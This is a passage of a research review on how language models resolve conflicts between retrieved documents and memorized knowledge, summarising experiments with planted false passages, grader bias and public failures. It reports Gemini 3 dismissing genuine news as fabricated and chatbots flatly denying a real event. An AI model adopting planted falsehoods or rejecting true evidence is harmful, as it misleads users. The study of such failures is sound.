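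Across the whole dataset, models followed a document less often the further its answer lay from the original value. For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the original page gave 30 mg. It accepted the page's answer when the page gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own when the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. This pattern protects better against large errors than small ones, and a reader might also miss a dose that is 50% too high.

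Models were also somewhat less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their memory answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in that answer. When it rose by ten percentage points, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. GPT-4 followed documents less often, and its confidence made more difference, when the prompt allowed it to use its own judgment than when the prompt required it to follow the text strictly.

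A model's confidence can help somewhat in choosing between its memory and a document. In a simple correction, Wu and colleagues compared how confident a model was in its answers with and without the document, relative to its usual confidence in each condition, and kept the more confident answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on cases where at least one source was right rose from 62% to 75%. However, it wrongly kept its memory answer about four times as often as before, though still much less often than it wrongly followed a document in the original test.

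Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, also separated right memories from wrong ones. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 18% when its memory was right and 51% when its memory was wrong. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. By the same measure, GPT-3.5, a model from the same line, by contrast kept only about 6% of its wrong answers in ClashEval.

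The design of the earlier test may explain part of the gap. Jin and colleagues contradicted correct memories with false passages written by ChatGPT, but the true passages they used to contradict wrong memories seem to have come from Wikipedia. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* found that models favor machine-written text. Scoring may also have contributed. Only 26% of ChatGPT's wordy closed-book answers matched the reference exactly, but on average they contained 60% of its words, so some answers counted as wrong may have been right. The seven smaller models in the study showed no consistent tendency to hold on to errors.

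### One experiment on 31 models

The studies above changed the models, the questions and the passages at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change produced a given result. A 2026 replication of an experiment in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) kept the passage to a single sentence and varied the rest. The original prompts state a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and tested them on two older families of open models, Pythia and GPT-2.

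Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city appeared in Pythia's training text. Pythia gave more memory answers for countries that appeared often, and fewer context answers when the false capital was a well-known city such as Beijing. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights, gave more memory answers. As model size grew, this increase appeared first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones. The researchers also identified attention heads that make one answer or the other more likely, which are discussed in a later section.

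Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran the capitals test on 31 open models of up to 32 billion weights, including recent ones from the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They added questions about athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' founders and headquarters, and official languages. Larger models again gave more memory answers. The rank correlation between size and memory use was 0.53 over all the questions (1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order). The effect of a country's frequency appeared in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

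Many small models that seemed to favor the document over memory had no remembered answer. Fouilhé and colleagues asked each model for the same facts without the false sentence. No GPT-2 model, and no Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, could name the author of any book, so their failure to give memory answers on that topic is not evidence that they favor the document.

Missing knowledge also seems to inflate the effect of size. Larger models probably do rely more on memory, but part of the trend arises because they have memorized more facts. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights could already recall most capitals and official languages, and the correlation between size and answering from memory was 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages. On the other four topics, where recall improved more with size, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.81.

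The replication also supports the main finding of Xie and colleagues. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the share of context answers rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points (range 1 to 57). For Qwen3-Base-8B, it rose from 39% to 97%.

Two further tests on the Pythia models suggest that coherence may not fully explain the results. In one, the researchers repeated the bare false sentence once, and the share of context answers reached 85–97% at every model size. In the other, they put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, and the share for Pythia-2.8B rose from 29% to 93%. The same filler had mixed effects in other model families, lowering the share by as much as 39 points in one Ministral model. Only the fluent passage shifted the share in the same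 direction in every family.

Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason, had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of memory answers by an average of 13 points in Qwen3, raised it by 21 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3, and lowered it by 5 points in the reasoning version. The shifts were larger on questions about book authors, where post-training cut memory answers by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and raised them by 62 points in the Ministral instruction model of the same size. A conclusion about whether post-training makes models favor documents or memory would therefore depend on which model family the researcher tested.

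The wording of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital in 0% of cases when the prompt used a question-and-answer format and in 95% when it ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". The paper's abstract gives 80 points as the largest change from wording alone, but the full results include this 95-point change. Changes of more than 65 points occurred in each of the newer model families, while the rate changed by 7 to 16 points in GPT-2 models.

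The two wordings arguably set different tasks, since "of course" suggests common knowledge and neither prompt specifies whether the model should accept the false sentence or correct it. Even so, a ratio measured with one wording is not a stable property of a model. The test may exaggerate the instability of deployed models, because Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without the chat format used in post-training, and allowed only ten tokens for a written answer, which left the reasoning models no room to reason.

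### From altered passages to retrieved ones

The main strength of this design is that a researcher can change one name, number or repetition and attribute the change in the answer to it, which is impossible with pages that differ in many ways at once. The olanzapine example uses five versions of the same page that differ only in the dose, and such a set would be very hard to find among real pages.

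The same control removes most of what a person would use to judge a page, such as who published the claim, when, and whether other sites agree. In the Apple example, the effective date in the article settles the conflict, but if an experimenter replaces "John Ternus" with the name of a random executive, no date can settle it. The model can then judge the claim only by its plausibility, so the experiments measure sensitivity to plausibility far better than the ability to weigh sources.

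Researchers also disagree about what a good result would be. Longpre and colleagues wanted the model to give the substituted name, because they saw reliance on memory as a cause of hallucination. Xie and colleagues worried that a model that does this is easy to deceive. Wu and colleagues scored answers by whether they were true. A memorization ratio of 4% is close to perfect by Longpre and colleagues' standard but alarming by Xie and colleagues'. To choose a standard for a particular system, a developer needs to know how often its documents are right, but in experiments with fabricated documents, the researchers set that rate themselves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset contains more errors than normal and that their rates do not describe ordinary use.

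They also tested a setup closer to ordinary retrieval by adding four related documents to the altered one. GPT-4o then followed the false document in 38% of cases, down from 58%. For Claude Opus, the rate fell from 29% to 24%, but its accuracy when the document was correct also fell, from 94% to 84%.

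## Experiments that keep the document and change the task

The experiments described so far varied the document and mostly set the same task, answering a question. Other experiments have kept the document and changed the instruction. The same model can follow a passage every time under one instruction and almost never under another, so whether it relies on memory or context depends on the instruction.

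### Five tasks for one passage

Sun and colleagues started from beliefs that a model held consistently and built five kinds of task around each one:

| Task | Instruction | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question | That sentence |
| Context only | Answer only from the passage | The passage's answer |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage and answer from your own belief | The model's belief |
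| Combined | Use the passage and your own knowledge | Both answers |
| RAG | Answer from two passages that disagree | Both answers |

All the tasks except copying were multiple-choice. Scoring did not depend on whether an answer was true, so in the memory-only task a model earned credit for repeating its own belief even if the belief was wrong.

A passage could agree with the model's belief, contradict it plausibly or contradict it implausibly. Suppose a model believes that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradicting passage might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. The plausible passages came from existing datasets, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the implausible ones.

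The passage influenced GPT-5.2's answers even when the model was told to answer only from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it remembered, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted that memory, and 71.8% when the passage was implausible. When told to answer only from the context, it still relied on memory at times, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones.

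The results for Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, include a further kind of passage, in which an added explanation argues for the rival answer:

| Passage | Accuracy, memory only | Accuracy, context only |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the belief | 76.7% | 87.4% |
| Plausible contradiction | 25.7% | 70.2% |
| Plausible contradiction with explanation | 4.1% | 85.5% |
| Implausible contradiction | 48.4% | 41.6% |

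The explanation raised accuracy by 15 points on the context-only task and cut it by 22 on the memory-only task. Any change that makes a passage more persuasive can be expected to have both effects, so a remedy tested only on context-only questions can look better than it is. Repeating the plausible passage until it was about as long as the explained one helped the context-only task at least as much and harmed the memory-only task less.

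Plausibility may not explain the whole difference between the two kinds of contradiction. Sun and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove any explanation when it wrote the implausible passages, so those passages also gave less evidence.

Contradiction had little effect on copying. On the combined task, the five open models hardly ever gave both answers. With a plausible contradiction, none did so in more than 2.1% of cases. Choosing one answer was reasonable, however, because the prompt only asked the models to combine their knowledge with a source that might be unreliable.

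Sun and colleagues also tested whether firmer wording would change the results, using instructions that ranged from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". They report that the pattern stayed the same. For Mistral-7B, this is true of the memory-only task, where accuracy was 47–55% with agreeing passages and 15–23% with plausible contradictions. On the context-only task, however, the pattern reversed, with accuracy of 44–46% with agreeing passages and 54–58% with contradicting ones, compared with 65% and 29% in the main experiment. The evidence that passages influence memory-only answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that memory influences context-only answers, at least for small models.

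### When a model marks the answers

Many benchmarks use a language model as a judge, which marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. This is a context-only task, because the judge should accept the reference even if it conflicts with what the model remembers. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and two people mark 50 free-text answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two people was 0.90, and GPT-4o's average agreement with them was 0.79.

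In one case, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. The passage said yes and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes", and the tested model had repeated the passage. GPT-4o had been told not to fact-check, but it marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

Fifty answers are too few to show how common such errors are. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on questions from four datasets after replacing the reference answers with false ones. For example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, so the judge should have marked "Joyce John II" right and "Buffon" wrong. With random replacements of this kind, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing. Judges'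 accuracy barely fell when the replacement matched their own mistaken belief, so the drop was probably caused by memory rather than trouble with the format.

Because GPT-5.2 lost so much accuracy on the memory-only task, Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be worse judges. The larger study's results suggest the opposite. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason before answering lost 14 points on the science questions, while the ordinary version lost 49. Asking an ordinary model to reason does not replace that training. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its loss on the science questions grew from 49 points to 66.

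Judge bias distorts scores most on benchmarks that test context-faithfulness with false passages. An answer that is faithful to a false passage is false, so a biased judge marks it wrong, and the models that follow the context best lose the most points. Sun and colleagues switched their main experiment to multiple-choice questions for this reason. Researchers who need free-text answers could first give their judge some false references and count how often its grades contradict them.

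### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that studies disagree about how stubborn models are because they have tested three different situations:

- In single-source updating, the prompt contains one document and nothing that brings up the model's own answer. The quality of the document matters most. The disagreement between Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues belongs here.
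- In competitive integration, the prompt contains both the document and the model's own answer. What matters most is how often the model met the fact in training.
- In task-appropriate selection, the instruction says which source to use, and this can override everything else.

To test the framework, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, with a one-sentence false claim for each. In one condition the claim simply preceded the question. In another, the same message reminded the model of the answer it had given earlier. In a third, the model's answer stood in the conversation as its own previous turn, and the claim followed. A separate test on 100 of the questions told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false claim:

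| Model | Claim alone | After a reminder | After its own turn | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false claim essentially every time. For GPT-5.5, changing the instruction therefore cut the rate from 100% to 6% with the same sentence in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash seems unable to resist a document unless told to, but with that instruction it resists almost as well as the other two commercial models.

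Once Claude Sonnet 4.6 had committed to an answer, it was less likely to give it up if the subject was popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views. It gave up 71.7% of its answers about popular subjects and 95.3% of those about obscure ones.

The effect of the instruction is so large that it would probably remain under better controls. The effect of prior commitment is less certain, because the follow-up message also told the model that a new source disagreed, which may have prompted caution. Jeripity Venkata didn't remove questions that the models could not answer, and closed-book accuracy ranged from 40% to 62%, so in many of these "conflicts" the document contradicted a wrong guess. Models are also more likely to know popular facts, and the analysis doesn't separate the effect of popularity from that of knowledge. As the paper acknowledges, some of the false claims were absurd, such as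 one that made an Assyrian king the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Removing the 60 claims that Llama had resisted when they were presented alone made the link between popularity and resistance about half as strong for that model, though still significant.

The paper has a single author and contains several slips. It credits *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, by Li, Chen and Tong, to someone else. It gives GPT-5.5's rate for obscure facts (94.6%) as the rate for well-known ones, which was 71.0%. It also misreads the 47% figure from Longpre and colleagues as the share of answers that came from memory. The three regimes are a useful way to sort experiments, but other researchers need to test the claim that each has its own main influence.

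The phrasing of a claim can affect whether a model believes it, even when the task stays the same. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and analysed the responses of 16 open models. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" persuaded the models more than most other wordings did. Hedged claims and reports of belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", persuaded them less. Discounting a reported belief is sensible, but a command provides no more evidence than a plain statement.

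### Telling a model to check

Lai and Huang (2026) found in *FutureBench* that telling a model to verify each passage before using it, as a developer worried about false documents might, can make matters worse. They took 3,629 questions about dated news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages for each: a true one that supports the right answer, a false one that supports a planted wrong answer, and an insufficient one that contains neither. They also tested each model without any passages to find which questions it could answer from memory.

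The Baseline prompt tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they conflict, to give the answer it believes is correct. The Verify prompt tells it to check that the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, to base its answer mainly on the passage, and to decline to answer if the passage fails the check. One question asks whom Joe Biden nominated as US health secretary in December 2020. Given a false passage naming Julian Castro, OpenAI's o4-mini still gave the right answer, Xavier Becerra, under Baseline, but answered Castro under Verify.

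These are the shares of false passages whose planted answer each model adopted, first under Baseline and then under Verify:

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 80.5% → 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 94.1% → 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 93.4% → 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 88.8% → 76.9% |
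| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6% → 60.9% |

On events before the cutoff, Verify increased false answers in all five models tested. For GPT-5.1, 552 of the 599 new false answers replaced correct Baseline answers. Verify also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. On 186 questions that it had answered correctly with either passage under Baseline, it accepted the false passage under Verify and declined to answer from the true one. A fluent false news report can easily pass a check for relevance and consistency, and these passages named no source for the model to assess.

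No model could answer more than 10% of the post-cutoff questions from memory, so the models had few correct answers to lose. On these questions, Verify increased false answers only in o4-mini and reduced them in three other models, almost entirely because those models declined to answer more often. Of the 247 false answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer gave, 243 became refusals and four became correct answers.

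Verify tells the model both to check the passage and to put it ahead of memory. To separate the effects of these two instructions, Lai and Huang wrote a Passage-first prompt that gives the passage priority without asking for a check, and ran it on the 902 most recent questions. Passage-first produced more false answers than Baseline in all five models tested, by 2 to 15 percentage points. Verify produced fewer than Passage-first in all five, by 2 to 18 points. For o4-mini, Passage-first added 15 points and switching to Verify removed only 2. For Llama 4 Maverick, Passage-first added 6 points and switching to Verify removed almost 18, so Verify produced fewer false answers than Baseline.

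The priority rule therefore seems to cause the harm, and the check seems to undo some of it. But this comparison covered only events after the cutoff, so it doesn't directly explain GPT-5.1's 32-point rise on earlier events. The prompts also treat insufficient passages differently, since Passage-first lets the model answer from memory, while Verify tells it to decline.

Adversarial-Aware, a prompt with the opposite priority, includes a warning that the passage may be deliberately misleading and an instruction to the model to trust its own knowledge in a conflict. On events before the cutoff, it restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under Verify, and at least 82% of those lost by each of the other four models. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of Baseline. Lai and Huang tried the prompt on the recent questions only with o4-mini. There, false answers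 fell from 82.3% under Baseline to 75.2%, and accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points.

This success depends on the kind of question. The name of Biden's nominee in December 2020 will never change, so a model that once learned it correctly is still right. But in October 2026, the same prompt would tell Claude Fable 5 that a page correctly naming John Ternus as Apple's chief executive was probably wrong. *When Context Misleads* (2026) likewise concludes that telling a model to be sceptical of its context does not by itself calibrate its trust.

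Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers in FutureBench, and no human checked its grades. GPT-5.1 gave the same grade to 92% of a balanced sample of 200 answers, and most disagreements were over answers that Gemini had classed as neither correct nor the planted falsehood. Such errors are unlikely to explain increases of 32 and 53 points.

### The same rule in newer models

Most of the models in these experiments have successors, so the exact percentages above may not hold for current models, but the effect of a priority rule has persisted in at least some newer ones. OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra since GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has succeeded DeepSeek V3, and Gemini 3 Flash has succeeded Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5, which is from a later generation than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude 3.7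 Sonnet.

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They altered one claim in each passage and counted how often a system adopted the false answer to a question it had answered correctly with no document. A strict instruction told the systems to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and a soft one let them override the documents with their own knowledge. Every system adopted more false answers under the strict instruction, and the average gap ranged from 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across three general question sets. On trivia questions, GPT-5.6 replaced 20% of its correct answers with false ones under the strict instruction and 8% under the soft one, compared with 16% and 6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

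The exact wording mattered much less than the rule. When Zhou and colleagues rephrased both instructions twice for two of the models, the gap stayed between 8 and 12 points. The gap was steadier than the results of Fouilhé and colleagues, whose prompts set no such rule.

Four systems trained to use search engines were the easiest to mislead. Even under the soft instruction, they gave up an average of 38% of their correct answers on the trivia questions, compared with 10% for the seven commercial and other large models. The systems also differ in many other ways, so the search training itself may not be the cause.

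The strict instruction had little benefit. With unaltered passages, average accuracy on the trivia questions was almost the same under both instructions. In a separate test of two small models on 500 questions, the strict instruction increased false answers by 14.0 and 9.7 points but did not clearly increase the number of wrong answers that a true passage corrected.

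## Real documents and systems in use

In most of the experiments above, researchers created the conflict deliberately. Conflicts also arise in ordinary retrieval, often because the model's memory is wrong or out of date and the document is right, which is the problem RAG is meant to solve. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this case with unaltered passages in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*.

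One study used six standard question sets in which each question comes with a real passage containing the answer. For each model tested, it discarded the questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage. A second model then removed any answer that the passage didn't contradict, such as one that was only too broad. This left wrong answers from memory, each paired with a correct passage. For example, when asked which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, a model answered malaria from memory, but the answer in the passage was cholera. Such conflicts made up between 14% and 82% of a question set, depending on the model and the set.

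The researchers then asked the remaining questions again with the passages. These are the averages over the six sets for two open models:

| Answer with the passage | Llama2-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| Same wrong answer as before | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| A different wrong answer | 21.3% | 20.6% |

The highest rate of kept answers in any set was 6.2%, for Mixtral on trivia questions. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. They contrast their result with the much higher rates that Longpre and colleagues found, although that study used an older model and false passages. Their result is closer to that of Xie and colleagues.

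The setup favored the passage over the models' memory. The prompt told the models to extract the answer directly from the context, and the researchers had chosen the prompt that gave the highest accuracy. Their filter also kept every wrong answer from memory, including guesses that a model would easily give up. Even so, the models gave a new wrong answer about ten times as often as they kept the old one. If a system like this gets a question wrong with a correct passage in the prompt, the model more likely misread the passage than stuck to its remembered answer.

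### When the old answer is in the new text

The few answers that models did keep were more likely than others to appear in the passage. For example, one question asked who was the main performer at the Super Bowl halftime show. The memory answer was Beyoncé, and the passage said that Coldplay had headlined the show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. For Llama2-7B, the wrong memory answer appeared in the passage in 32–88% of the cases where the model kept it, depending on the question set, compared with 5–28% of all conflicts. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect parametric bias.

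These errors could also come from misreading. A passage that names three performers is harder to read than one that names a single performer, and a model that picks the wrong name will sometimes pick the one it remembered. To test this, the researchers blanked out the start of the wrong answer wherever it appeared in the text. Llama2-7B then kept its memory answer less often (0.7% instead of 2.2% on one set), but it mostly gave a different wrong answer, and its correct answers did not increase. Misreading therefore probably explains some of these cases.

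Adding the model's wrong answer below the passage isolates the bias better. In one example, the passage listed the BBC stations that would broadcast a game. The model had wrongly answered "talkSPORT" from memory, so the researchers added the line "Unrelated text: talkSPORT" below the passage. On the question set SQuAD, additions like this raised the rate at which Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer from 0.4% to 12.0% and cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 77.3%. Mixtral's rate rose from 0.1% to 2.8% on SQuAD and from 6.2% to 16.1% on trivia. The passage hadn't changed and the added line made no claim, so the presence of the name caused the increase. Part of the effect might come from adding any stray name, which could be tested by adding a wrong name that the model had not remembered.

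This bias matters most for facts that change, because an article about a change usually mentions what was true before. The headline in the Apple example names both John Ternus and Tim Cook. An experimenter who replaces the original name throughout a passage removes the old name, and with it the cause of the bias. Larger models and extra training on the task reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, though all the models tested are now old.

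### What a search engine returns

Kortukov and colleagues gave each model one passage that always contained the answer, but search results don't always contain it. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and searched for each one on Google and Bing. Software split the resulting pages into paragraphs and picked the most relevant. These paragraphs and the fact-checkers' own summaries became the passages in DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 claim-passage pairs. Two people labeled each passage as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient to decide.

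About half of the automatically retrieved passages had no clear stance or lacked the necessary information, whereas synthetic passages are written to settle the question. The researchers compared DRUID with two synthetic datasets: CounterFact, a set of very short statements, and ConflictQA, which contains the machine-written passages of Xie and colleagues. DRUID's real passages were longer, contained more hedging, and were less likely to repeat the names in the claim.

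They also contradicted the model less often. Llama 3.1 8B first judged each claim without a passage. Its judgment conflicted with 58% of the supporting passages in DRUID, 97% of those in CounterFact, and 71% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA. The paper describes conflicts as rare in retrieved data, which seems inconsistent with 58%. They are less common than in datasets built to contain them, and the 58% excludes passages with no clear stance, which can't conflict with the model's judgment. But fact-checkers choose claims that people dispute, so DRUID can't be used to estimate how often conflicts occur with everyday questions.

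To measure how far a passage moved a model, Hagström and colleagues looked at the probabilities of three verdicts: true, false and none. If a passage changes a verdict's probability from p to p′, the change counts as a share of the largest one possible in that direction:

- (p′ − p) / (1 − p) for a rise
- (p′ − p) / p for a fall

A refuting passage that raises "false" from 60% to 80% therefore produces half the possible rise, or 0.5. The final score averages the values for the three verdicts, reversing the sign for those the passage doesn't support. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the passage pushed the model away from the passage's conclusion.

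Refuting passages often had negative scores in the synthetic datasets but rarely in DRUID. Supporting passages had less influence in DRUID than in the synthetic datasets. Planted conflicts therefore made the two models tested look more resistant to refuting passages, and more easily persuaded by supporting ones, than they were with real text.

In ConflictQA, supporting passages that shared more words with the claim influenced Llama more, but in DRUID this correlation was low. References to outside sources mattered little in either dataset. Refuting passages had more influence when they came from fact-checking sites and less when they were long. Hagström and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers' articles combine several persuasive features, such as direct language and multiple arguments. But these articles also often discuss the exact claim in question, and correlations can't show which feature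 is responsible.

The effect of memory strength also differs with real text. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured memory strength as the probability of a model's top answer when it had no passage. Across the models they tested on CounterFact, stronger memory went with less use of contradicting text (a rank correlation of −0.44). The correlation was close to zero (0.09) on Wikipedia passages with substituted names and positive (0.26) on DRUID. The DRUID figure partly reflects a different skill, because many of its "conflicting" passages were insufficient and the right response was "none". In the same study, several techniques for increasing the use of context achieved near-perfect scores on contradicting CounterFact statements without comparable gains on the other two datasets. A remedy tested only on CounterFact may therefore help much less in a working system.

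The pages a system retrieves may also disagree with each other. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), annotators read up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 unambiguous questions and found more than one answer for about 25% of them. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, cite an estimate that 57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs, so the rate evidently depends on the queries and on what counts as a contradiction. Neither figure measures conflict with a model's memory, but an outdated page among the results can trigger parametric bias.

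### When a software library changes

Programming offers a test beyond question answering. Programmers use libraries of ready-made functions, and each library has an application programming interface (API), the names and rules for calling those functions. When developers change an API, a model trained before the change will remember the old version.

*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) uses invented conflicts, though its title suggests a study of such changes. The researchers had three small Llama 3 models write a program, then told them that a function or operator they had used was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The models mostly kept using it. For operators, which are basic symbols such as the plus sign, that may be reasonable, since Python is very unlikely to drop one. The study belongs with the other experiments on implausible passages.

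Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, used 270 real changes to Python libraries. All of them came after December 2023, and the 11 models tested had earlier cutoffs. Each prompt described a change and asked for a short program that used the updated function. Half the runs compared here also included the library's documentation:

| | Description only | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
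| Programs that adopted the change, at least partly | 74.6% | 92.9% |
| Programs that ran, among those that adopted it | 42.6% | 66.4% |

Changes to existing functions were the hardest for the models. Even with documentation, only 58% of the programs that adopted such a change ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function, such as a new parameter, creates a stronger conflict with memory than a replacement does. The 97 entirely new functions involved little conflict because the models had no earlier version to remember.

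The paper concludes that outdated patterns persist even when the prompt contains the new specification, but its analysis of failures suggests that these patterns explain only some of the errors. When the prompt also told the models to reason first and then check their code, 195 of 2,970 programs failed to adopt the change. About 29% of those 195, or roughly 2% of all programs, used the old function, alone or alongside the new one. The 2% figure is close to the rate at which models kept wrong answers in the study by Kortukov and colleagues.

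The true share is probably somewhat higher. GPT-4o mini, for example, was given the documentation for NumPy's new function `unique_values` but called the older `unique`, which the researchers classed as an omission. Wrong parameters may also come from memory. But of the 781 programs that adopted the change and still failed to run, 48% failed for reasons unrelated to it. The models were small or are now old. Testing them on unchanged functions would show how many of these errors they make anyway.

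### Failures in public use

Public incidents include failures in both directions. In May 2024, Google's AI-written search answers told users to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran trace the advice to a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article, citing an account by Liz Reid, Google's head of search. The answers were false even though they were faithful to the retrieved pages. Pham Van and Tran also write that the model "knew better", which is likely, but they give no closed-book answer from the model to support it.

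In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he supplied news articles and images, but the model dismissed them as fabricated and listed supposed signs that real Wikipedia entries were machine-generated. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, explains that Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the search tool. Once he did, the model checked the headlines and accepted the date.

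This was a context-memory conflict in the strict sense. Unlike in the experiments of Kortukov and colleagues, nobody had told Gemini to extract its answers from the text, and the articles came from a user who was arguing with it. Gemini accepted the same news when it arrived through search, which suggests that its response depended on how the news reached it, though this was a single conversation.

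The Venezuelan case is less clear. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about the event. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired as saying it used the free, default versions a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, rejected the premise of the question and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

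Both services that failed could search the web, but they don't necessarily do so for every question. Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) infers that ChatGPT had wrongly decided not to search the first time. This is plausible, but many more reports were online by then, so ChatGPT may instead have searched the first time and found too little. Perplexity explained its failure differently, telling Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and assigned it fewer computing resources.

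If ChatGPT did not search, only the user's premise in the prompt contradicted its memory. In that case, the error came from not searching, and training the model to trust retrieved documents would not have prevented it.

### Why the cause of an error stays hidden

Suppose that an assistant with a search tool names Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive in October 2026. At least four different faults could produce that answer, and each leaves its evidence in a different place:

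| Possible fault | Evidence needed to identify it |
|---|---|
| The assistant did not search | The log of its searches |
| The search returned only outdated pages | The retrieved passages |
| The developer's instructions favored memory | The system prompt |
| The model kept its memory answer despite a correct page | The passages and a closed-book probe of the same model |

The system prompt is a set of instructions a developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Users typically see the question, the answer and perhaps some links, but not the exact passages the model received, and they can't reliably reconstruct the process later. CJR notes that AI companies don't disclose how their services decide when to search, and that the method probably changes constantly.

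Errors that come from a document are easier to recognize. Advice to put glue on pizza is so odd that a forum post with the same advice is an obvious possible source, although the model could also have seen the post in training. An outdated answer, however, fits every row of the table. Counts of public incidents therefore can't show whether memory or context causes more errors. A developer who keeps complete logs can find out which one caused a particular error by rerunning the question on the same model version, with and without the recorded passages.

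## Studies that look inside the model

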